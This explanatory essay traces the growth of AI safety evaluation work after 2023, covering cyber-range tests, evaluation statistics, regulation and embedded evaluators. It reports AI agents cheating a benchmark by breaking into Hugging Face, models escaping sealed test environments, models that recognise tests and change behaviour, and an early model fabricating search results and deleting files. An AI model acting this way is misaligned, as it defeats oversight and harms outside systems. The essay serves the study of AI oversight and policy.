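# The growth of AI safety evaluations work after 2023, and whether it drew too many researchers

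## What are dangerous-capability and safety evaluations?

An AI safety evaluation, or eval, is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave, used to help judge its safety. The best-known evaluations test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon or breaking into a computer network. In May 2023, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues wrote in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that very few existing tests aimed at harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Government institutes, AI companies and independent non-profits have since hired many researchers to build and run such tests, and people in the field now disagree about whether they hired too many. Some argue that evaluators document dangers while too few people work on reducing them, and others that good evaluations and people who can build them are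 still in short supply. Both arguments depend on what counts as an evaluation and how much its results can prove.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. A propensity evaluation tests what the model tends to do when it has a choice. Shevlane and colleagues called propensity evaluations "alignment evaluations" and wanted them to check whether a model resists being shut down, pursues long-term goals that nobody gave it, or can be drawn into colluding with other AI systems against people.

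Capability (what a model can do) and propensity (what it tends to do) require different evidence. One clean success proves that a model has a capability, but no single observation proves that it is well behaved, because it might act differently in situations the testers did not stage. For example, a chatbot's statement that it does not mind being shut down is poor evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent the shutdown.

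Safeguard evaluations test the protections around a model. The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests advanced models for the British government. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that developers use to stop people from getting harmful information or actions from a model. Under its procedure, a developer first states what the safeguards must prevent and, ideally, which attackers they should stop. The developer then lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, and plans regular retests, because people keep finding new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). Finally, the developer judges whether the evidence is good enough.

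The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, separates capability tests from safeguard tests partly by timing. Testers measure a model's maximal capability before the developer adds guardrails, using every available tool, including further training. They test the safeguards afterwards, mostly with prompts. A model can therefore do alarmingly well on a capability test and still refuse most harmful requests once released. The taxonomy also covers uplift studies, which test people. For example, one group attempts steps of a protocol for synthesising a pathogen with an AI model's help, while a control group attempts them with web search alone. The difference between the groups' results is an estimate of how much danger the model adds.

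### Where evaluation stops and mitigation starts

Mitigation research aims to reduce a risk rather than measure it, for example by training models to behave better, building safeguards or monitoring systems in use. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a 2025 conference of AI scientists, divides safety research into Assessment (evaluating risks), Development (creating trustworthy systems) and Control (monitoring and intervening after deployment). Under this division, evaluations belong to Assessment, and most mitigation research belongs to Development and Control. Its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, still has a separate chapter on risk assessment.

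Real projects can mix evaluation with mitigation. Red-teaming is a structured attempt to find a model's flaws, often by human experts who play a particular adversary, and the Frontier Model Forum treats it as a method of evaluation. But a red-teamer who finds a new jailbreak has also found something to fix. If the same team then uses its successful prompts to train a filter, part of its work is mitigation.

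Alignment auditing is harder to classify. An auditor searches a model for goals or habits that its developer did not intend, and may study the model's internal workings as well as its behaviour, since behaviour alone may not reveal them. Shevlane and colleagues wanted evaluations to include such internal analysis, for instance to detect when a model's outputs contradict its internal knowledge. Much the same work is also called interpretability research, which many people would classify as alignment research.

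One workable rule is to classify projects by what they produce. Evaluation produces findings about a model, while mitigation changes the model or the protections around it. Under this rule, red-teaming and auditing are mostly evaluation, and building a safeguard is mitigation even if the builders test it afterwards. Other people could reasonably draw the line elsewhere, and the choice changes the totals considerably. Evaluations may look dominant if the headcount includes every red-teamer, auditor and safeguards analyst, but may look like a small specialism if it includes only dangerous-capability testers.

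### One evaluation, step by step

AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, "The Last Ones", is a good example of a dangerous-capability evaluation. These evaluations start with a threat model, a specific account of who might do what harm and how. In this one, an attacker who already has a foothold in a small company's poorly defended network directs an AI model to take over the rest.

Evaluators then turn that story into a task a model can attempt. AISI already had capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver exploits a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". By April 2026 these were becoming easy for the best models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had a 73% success rate on expert-level challenges that no model could complete a year earlier. But these puzzles test skills in isolation,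 while a real intrusion links dozens of steps across many machines. The Last Ones therefore has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of a simulated network. AISI left out active defenders, some defensive tools that real companies often have, and any penalty for actions that would set off an alarm.

The next element is elicitation, the effort made during a test to bring out a model's full ability. AISI told the model to attack, gave it network access and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the fragments of text a language model reads and writes). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which reuses AISI's data from the range, describes further choices of this kind. Software replaces the early part of a long session with a summary, so the model can work past the limit on how much text it can take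 in at once. The model is also told whether it has completed the whole task, but not whether it has made partial progress.

Evaluators use a human baseline to interpret the score. AISI estimates that the full attack would take a person 20 hours. For its smaller cyber tasks, AISI timed experts on over a third and relied on expert estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, notes that different experts could have been faster or slower.

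The score is the number of steps completed. In April Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, which implies that its seven unsuccessful attempts averaged about 18. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May AISI reported that a later saved version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a second range focused on industrial control technology, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

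The last step is to compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability, set in advance, at which a company or regulator says it will require extra safeguards or other action. Companies set these thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, their published policies on dangerous capabilities. AISI's two reports don't set a threshold for the range, such as a number of completed attacks that would count as too many. Instead, AISI judged that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone has gained access, and ranked the model against earlier ones. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) calls this kind of ranking a relative capability assessment. It is most useful when a new model scores below an older one whose risks people already understand. If a model beats all its predecessors, the ranking shows that capabilities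 have increased but gives little indication of how close the model is to being dangerous.

### What ten attempts can establish

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. For 3 successes in 10, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard method for small counts, runs from about 7% to 65%. The lower end is the true success rate at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would. For 6 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 26% to 88%. Both intervals assume that attempts are independent and share one underlying success rate.

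The April result therefore proves that Mythos Preview could complete the attack, but its true success rate could be as low as one in fifteen or as high as two in three. The counts on The Last Ones also don't show that the May checkpoint was better. If nine successes fell at random among twenty attempts, a split at least as uneven as three and six would occur about 37% of the time. The case for real improvement also depends on the Cooling Tower results. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, gives a similar caution about a different set of cyber tests, where the samples were large enough to show that bigger token budgets help but too small to determine the true success rates precisely.

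Suppose instead that a model fails all ten attempts. If its true success rate is p, the chance of ten straight failures is (1 − p)^10, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 26%. Ten straight failures are therefore compatible with a model that succeeds one time in four. By the same standard, ruling out success rates above 5% takes 59 straight failures, and ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300.

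Attackers, meanwhile, have no need of reliability. At a true success rate of 5%, a ten-attempt test records no success at all about 60% of the time, yet someone who can make 100 independent attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once. The price may not stop them. On AISI's smaller cyber tasks an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. (Against a live target the attempts would hardly be independent, since a clumsy first try may alert the victim.)

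### Why a failed test is weak evidence

Running more attempts fixes only the sampling problem. A test can also fail for reasons that repetition won't reveal, and The Last Ones is an unusually clear example. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model AISI tested could complete the range with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who capped each attempt at 10 million tokens could have run a thousand attempts, seen them all fail, and underestimated what the models could do despite calculating a very narrow confidence interval.

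AISI concludes that if a model's score is still rising when its token budget runs out, the score is a lower bound on its ability. On AISI's cyber tasks, for example, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time) from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. AISI also gives the hypothetical case of a model whose success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, which could put it over a threshold.

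Extra budget does not always raise scores. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget limits. A score that has levelled off is therefore better evidence of the limit of a model's ability than a low score alone. However, McFadyen and colleagues warn that a plateau can also come from a time limit, a cap on the number of turns or poor handling of long sessions.

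Token budgets are the easiest part of elicitation to measure, but results also depend on prompting. *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024), from Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator in London, cited experiments in which subtle changes to prompt formatting moved the scores of open-source models by up to 76 percentage points. It also noted that new prompting techniques kept raising the scores of existing models, so nobody could be sure a negative result would hold up under the next one. Those examples are from 2023 and earlier, but the reasoning still applies. When a tester reports that a model cannot do something, the evidence shows only that a certain amount and kind of effort did not get the model to do it.

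A success in an evaluation proves more than a failure, within limits. Mythos Preview's three completed attacks show that it can take over AISI's simulated network, but AISI acknowledges that they don't show how it would perform against a network monitored by people.

### The case for evaluations in 2023

Beth Barnes gave one of the early arguments for building a safety strategy on evaluations, despite their imperfections. She led ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center that later became the independent organisation METR. In a 2023 talk, she began by asking how an AI catastrophe would happen. She argued that somebody would have to build or deploy the dangerous system, probably without meaning harm. They would either wrongly think it was safe, or know the risk and go ahead because they expected a competitor to do something just as dangerous.

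She argued that good measurement helps with both problems. It corrects the mistaken belief directly, and it eases the competitive pressure because developers who disagree about how dangerous AI will become can still commit to adopting a particular protection if a particular test comes out badly. A company that expects no danger gives up little by making this commitment.

ARC Evals first tested for autonomous replication, meaning whether a model could copy itself to new servers, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, with fine-tuning allowed. The team gave a language model tools for running code and set it subtasks, one of which was to improve the program that connected it to those tools. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 searched a file for the relevant code, found nothing, and then invented a summary of matches. On other occasions it deleted the files on its own server. Barnes concluded that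 such models were safe only because they lacked the ability to do harm, not because they refused to, so she saw no need yet for propensity tests in the safety argument. She acknowledged that the tests were expensive and subjective, because people had to simulate the outside world whenever a task involved crime or fraud and had to judge some of the outcomes by eye. The expense did not worry her much, since a developer spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model could spend a few percent of that on checking it.

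A few months after that early work, Shevlane and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and other organizations, turned the idea into a plan for governance. Evaluation results would be used in a risk assessment, which would inform or bind decisions about training, release and security. As a cautious default, they proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued harmful ends itself. A developer with a worrying result could delay or pause training, change the training method, build a smaller model, or restrict or cancel the release.

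### Where the chain could break

Both versions rely on the same chain. Evaluators measure a dangerous ability, the result crosses a threshold, and somebody acts.

Evaluations can miss a dangerous capability because of weak elicitation or because nobody thought of the right threat. Barnes acknowledged that a replication test would miss a model with narrow scientific skill that helped somebody build a biological weapon. Developers can also spoil a test by training a model on it, even by accident. A model may also behave well because it recognises the test, which Shevlane and colleagues raised as a future possibility. By February 2026, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a release about an international scientific review, reported that some models can already distinguish evaluation from deployment and alter their behaviour accordingly.

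Evaluators may also have tested the wrong version of a model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* traces part of a dispute over Mythos Preview to differences between two versions. Some people had judged the model on benchmark results from an early internal version, while participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted-access programme, received a much stronger version from April.

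The threshold is a separate weak point because someone has to set it in advance, tie it to a test and keep that test hard enough to distinguish between models near the threshold. AISI already expects cyber ranges without defenders to become too easy to tell the most capable models apart. Apollo Research also observed in 2024 that if a failed evaluation blocks a profitable release, the company may contest it in court, where the evaluators will have to defend their methods.

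Someone then has to act on the result, which depends more on incentives and authority than on testing. The record of the past three years should show whether developers have changed course because of evaluation results. The original theory also required that developers have something useful to do in response, since a bad result can justify a delay but doesn't supply a safeguard that works. Barnes hoped that evaluations might give researchers something like an extra year to work on alignment once models had become very capable.

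## How did governments and companies create demand for evaluations?

Much of the demand for evaluations since 2023 comes from rules of the form "if a model can do X, then do Y", which require someone to find out whether the model can do X. Companies first wrote such rules into their own policies, and governments later wrote them into law. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) gives two early examples. OpenAI's framework at the time let it release only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower once safeguards were in place. OpenAI rated o1-preview medium for persuasion and for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it could release the model. Anthropic placed its Claude 3 models at the second level of its own scale, and most of the expensive protections began only at the third level.

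Both companies had to run the tests to find out that their frameworks required nothing further. Under if-then commitments, a company must test every new model but add mitigations only when a model crosses a threshold. While models stay below the thresholds, a framework produces a lot of testing and little extra mitigation. Some of the growth in evaluations after 2023 therefore came from how the rules were structured and did not require anyone to decide that testing deserved more people than mitigation.

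Laws often use a threshold that is easier to check, based on the amount of computation used to train a model, which a developer can count without running any evaluations. The threshold only determines which companies have duties, and the rest of the law determines whether those duties include testing.

### Summits, institutes and an executive order

Some companies were testing before any government required it. Anthropic's chief executive told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that the company had built evaluations for precursors of long-term risks and had submitted its models to independent evaluators (Amodei, 2023). That same month, seven American developers promised the White House that internal and external testers would test their models before release for risks including biological and cyber risks. In September, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes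 as the first policy of its kind.

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to notify the Commerce Department and share the results of their red-team tests. It did not require companies to act on bad results. The order also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to write guidance on how to test. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting requirement.

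At the Bletchley summit, which the British government hosted on 1 and 2 November 2023, governments and several leading developers made a non-binding agreement that states should have a part in testing new models before and after release. Britain turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own institute inside NIST. Neither could compel a company to hand over a model. The American institute relied on voluntary agreements, which it signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The institutes still created demand for evaluations because they had to build tests and hire people who could run them, whether or not anyone had to act on the results.

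At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and to assess its models against that level. In the extreme case, if a company could not keep a model's risks below its threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged its own results, and nobody could penalise a company that broke its commitments.

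### New names and narrower remits

Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. The British government renamed its institute in February and said the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The government said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

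The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The Commerce Department kept the voluntary testing agreements with developers and told CAISI to concentrate on demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also told CAISI to compare American systems with those of foreign rivals, look for back doors in foreign models, and resist foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome.

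Dangerous-capability evaluations kept official support through both changes because they have an obvious use in national security. A government that dislikes AI regulation may still want to know whether a model can attack a power grid. Most of the tests that lost official support measured social harms such as discrimination, so the renaming narrowed the demand for evaluations more than it reduced it.

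### What European law requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them. Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, as established with technical tools such as benchmarks. Apollo Research complained in 2024 that nobody had specified those capabilities, so evaluators had to guess which tests would identify them. In practice the Act relies on a presumption that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations qualifies.

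The compute threshold makes the size of the legal demand hard to predict. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years unless the European Commission raised it or gave companies a quick way to contest the presumption that their models are covered.

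*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires the developer to evaluate its model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, including adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Unlike Biden's order, the article requires mitigation, but it does not specify any capability that would trigger a particular response.

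The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives most of the detail on how the EU expects developers to test their models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered its safety chapter the clearest account of this up to then. A company that signs the code runs light evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points it defines by time, training compute or stage of development. Before putting the model on the market, it does a full assessment, identifying the risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier it has reached so far.

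Of the rules discussed here, this one most firmly requires a company to take further action when a result is unacceptable. But the company still largely decides when that requirement applies, since it defines its own risk tiers and its own criteria for what is acceptable. Lenient tiers would satisfy the procedure unless the Commission objected.

The Code also creates work for outsiders, because its Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators to test the model. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a company is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it could not appoint a qualified evaluator. The first draft was stricter. The Decoder quoted it as requiring enough independent expert testing before deployment, for example by the Commission's AI Office and suitable third parties. Model developers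 may have argued for the exemptions, since they had their own workshops during the drafting, as the European Commission announced with the third draft. A shortage of evaluators would also have been enough to justify the second exemption.

Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting Article 55. The Commission had little power to enforce this until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give companies a reason to keep evaluation records that would withstand hostile scrutiny, and may also make the AI Office a customer for tests.

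### American states and an undecided Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue of at least $500 million. Lawfare notes that both this law and New York's use that revenue threshold. Developers do the testing, and they must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part. SB 53 sets no capability threshold, so a company has to act on a bad result only if its own framework promises that it will. Breaking that promise now violates state law.

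New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's law, requiring companies to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. This guarantees work for outside auditors, whereas a company can comply with a transparency law using only its own staff. It is less certain how much of the auditors' work will be testing models, because an auditor can spend a year checking whether a company followed its procedures without testing whether a model can write an exploit.

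Two California bills from 2025 proposed state oversight of AI auditors. SB 813, as first drafted, would have had the state license private bodies to certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. Neither proposal depended on a model having a dangerous capability. SB 813 would have created demand for assessments because developers would pay for them to lower their legal exposure.

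Demand can also shrink when lawmakers weaken or reject AI rules. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a version built around notices to consumers. The privacy group EPIC says the new version removed many important testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). A Utah bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable".

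Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft from June that would have frozen state rules for three years. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced its successor, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would apply only to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, and would stop states from imposing new requirements on them for risk transparency, incident reporting and third-party audits. On 19 November Trahan proposed a change that would let more protective state laws stand, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that the full text was still unpublished. The change could decide whether an audit requirement like Illinois's survives.

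The November elections gave Democrats majorities in Congress. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring finds support in both parties for requiring frontier developers to have risk frameworks, but expects divided government to make the timing and scope of any law uncertain. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that a Utah legislator, a technology lobbyist and a privacy advocate were still debating in Washington on 1 December whether federal law should override state laws.

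### The White House Accord and the embedded evaluators

The newest source of demand is voluntary and arose from security incidents in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had escaped from supposedly sealed test environments into the real systems of outside organisations.

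On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four layers. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls, and a committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. No law currently requires companies to follow the accord, though the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a line saying that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method, so each company can choose its own.

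On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. Embedded evaluators work inside the company, where they can watch training, read internal records and question staff, whereas ordinary external evaluators receive a nearly finished model for a short time.

Anthropic began with METR. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model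 architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will evaluate models and test them adversarially. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although the two firms already run a joint business group. Some evaluators have argued in an open letter that nobody who has other significant commercial business with a developer should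 do this work.

OpenAI's arrangement, which it announced on 16 November, is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four organisations:

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and a separate test of its monitoring |
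| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations catch behaviour such as deception |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research has six people and four months for its pilot with OpenAI, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Apollo's assessors may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. They may publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally attests to it or they can confirm it independently, though they may report that OpenAI refused to attest.

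Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In the same article, OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz concludes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the programme plausibly satisfies the accord but falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right, because the accord requires only an independent assessment of a company's controls, and a person with a list of approved colleagues and no access to internal chat has nothing like an employee's access.

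The published terms at both companies cover access and publication. They do not require either company to pause or change anything because of what an evaluator finds. Under the accord, companies do promise to fix the problems, but each company judges when it has done so.

### How the thresholds chose the subjects

Nearly all these documents name the same few dangers. Biden's order covered models that could help non-experts make CBRN weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks or evade human control through deception. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by a similar list, but covers only harm involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the Code of Practice requires particular attention to CBRN risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity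 and chemical threats.

Testers built tests for the dangers on the lists. A company whose framework has a biological threshold needs a biological test for each major release, and a second company with the same threshold can use much of the same test. A danger that no framework names has no such customer. Large-scale persuasion appears on only some of the lists. OpenAI had a persuasion category in 2024 and the Code includes manipulation, but neither SB 53 nor the accord lists it. A team that specialises in persuasion can therefore expect fewer buyers than a team that builds cyber ranges.

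Companies sometimes listed capabilities before good tests for them existed. Naming a threshold creates demand for a test immediately, but developing a good one can take a small team months. Most company frameworks in 2024 mentioned autonomy, and some mentioned a model's ability to speed up AI research. According to Apollo Research, people often used SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems from the code-sharing site GitHub, as a stand-in for both. Many of the problems were ambiguous or impossible to solve, and engineers had to check a new version by hand. In October 2024 Anthropic was still defining some of the thresholds that would require its fourth level of safeguards, so nobody could yet build a complete set of tests for them.

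The incidents of 2026 have again changed what evaluators are asked to study. The accord includes a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This concerns the models' propensity to hack, since the Hugging Face attack had already shown that they could. OpenAI's four assessors are also examining subversion, monitoring and training, and none of them is assigned to measure uplift in biology. Part of the new demand therefore concerns the company and its controls as much as a model's abilities, which brings evaluators closer to mitigation than the thresholds of 2023 did.

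### Did the evaluators create their own demand?

The dates suggest that evaluators helped shape the rules that governments and companies wrote, as well as responding to them. ARC Evals' replication tests and the governance plan of Shevlane and colleagues, which evaluators and company staff wrote together, both came before any company had published a threshold. ARC Evals made the public case for responsible scaling policies in September, the month Anthropic released the first one. States later required developers to publish a framework, a kind of document that evaluators and companies had already worked out between them.

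METR publishes a survey of the common elements of company safety policies, updated in December 2025, that anyone drafting a new policy or bill can use as a template. Anthropic, which both buys and performs evaluations, urged governments around the time of the Paris summit to support the measurement of cyber, CBRN and autonomy risks, including by third parties. It also backed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The Decoder reports that Amodei went further in a 2026 essay, calling for compulsory third-party tests for cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, with a government agency able to block a model.

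Evaluators have a stake in this demand. *The Evals Gap*, written by an evaluation organisation, argues that governments should fund such organisations and change market incentives in their favour, so a reader can reasonably discount its urgency. But some of its evidence is easy to verify. The Act did require someone to identify capabilities that nobody had specified, which was a problem regardless of who pointed it out. The people who know what a test needs are mostly those who build tests, so any competent rule would probably have drawn on their expertise.

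The stronger evidence that evaluators alone did not create the demand for their work is that they went so long without getting what they wanted. When GPT-4 was released, ARC noted that it had not tested the final version or done its own fine-tuning, both of which it needed for a reliable judgement. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots and calls for formal arrangements with guaranteed access. In November 2024, after two summits, an executive order and a dozen or more company promises, Apollo Research still found little incentive to pay for or build evaluations, because most of the work rested on voluntary commitments. By then, rules had created plenty of demand inside companies and government institutes, but much less for independent evaluators.

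Embedded access had a similar history. Evaluators had supplied the idea well in advance, but the companies accepted it only after an incident and the political pressure that followed. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before their public release, which implies that testing a finished model comes too late. Between February and March 2026 it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents inside the companies, and the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes METR's access to their most capable internal models. Anthropic and OpenAI did not promise evaluators a place inside the companies until after the Hugging Face attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published on the day of the accord, uses the attack as its leading example, because the behaviour arose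 in development, long before a test of the final version could have caught it.

Even then, the companies decided how much scrutiny to accept. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly and disclose limits on their access. A day later, Anthropic's terms let METR publicly dispute redactions. OpenAI's terms let Apollo explain what it could not examine, but kept the list of approved employees. Both companies also choose their own evaluators, which experts cited by Reuters see as a threat to the evaluators' independence.

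## How did researchers and money move into evaluations?

When governments and companies began hiring evaluators in 2023, many more people wanted to work on AI safety than organisations could employ. Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research that year and soon had more good applicants than places. In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (Hobbhahn, 2023), he guessed that the field had between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as openings. The low figure covers people who could do something useful within a month of starting, and the high figure adds those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. He admitted he had no solid method, and as the founder of a new organisation he had a reason to think the field needed more of them.

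Figures from a training programme also support this. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers for a few months. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) reports that 429 people applied for that winter's cohort and 63 got in. Some unsuccessful applicants had perfect scores on a programming test. An application is weaker evidence than a job offer, but MATS was short of money and mentors' time and said it could not take every good applicant.

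People who failed to get a job could still apply for a grant to do independent research. Hobbhahn thought this suited very few of them, because grants were hard to get, most people preferred to work in a team, and hardly anyone with a family or an established career would take the risk. He also knew of people at technology companies who would move into safety for a secure job but not for a grant. A salaried post in evaluations could therefore attract people who would otherwise have done no safety research.

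Senior researchers were scarcer. Hobbhahn conceded that mentors were a bottleneck and that the large AI companies usually hired anyone with the experience to lead a research agenda. A new evaluation team could fill its junior posts from the surplus, but it had to compete with other safety teams for someone to run it.

He suggested that funders give groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year, so trying out a new team would have cost at most $1.5 million. By 2026 Apollo could spare a team for its embedded pilot at OpenAI.

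### Britain's institute

The British government built one of the largest public teams. *Second Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (Buckley, 2024) said in January 2024 that the institute's research team had tripled in capacity. By mid-2026 the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, had more than 100 technical staff, plus separate policy, operations and strategy teams. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the total at roughly 100 employees, which probably excludes some of these staff.

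Besides Hobbhahn's frustrated applicants, the institute hired many people who already had good jobs. A 2025 ministerial answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the places its technical staff came from. Others came from universities and the intelligence agencies. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team, and Adam Beaumont, the interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

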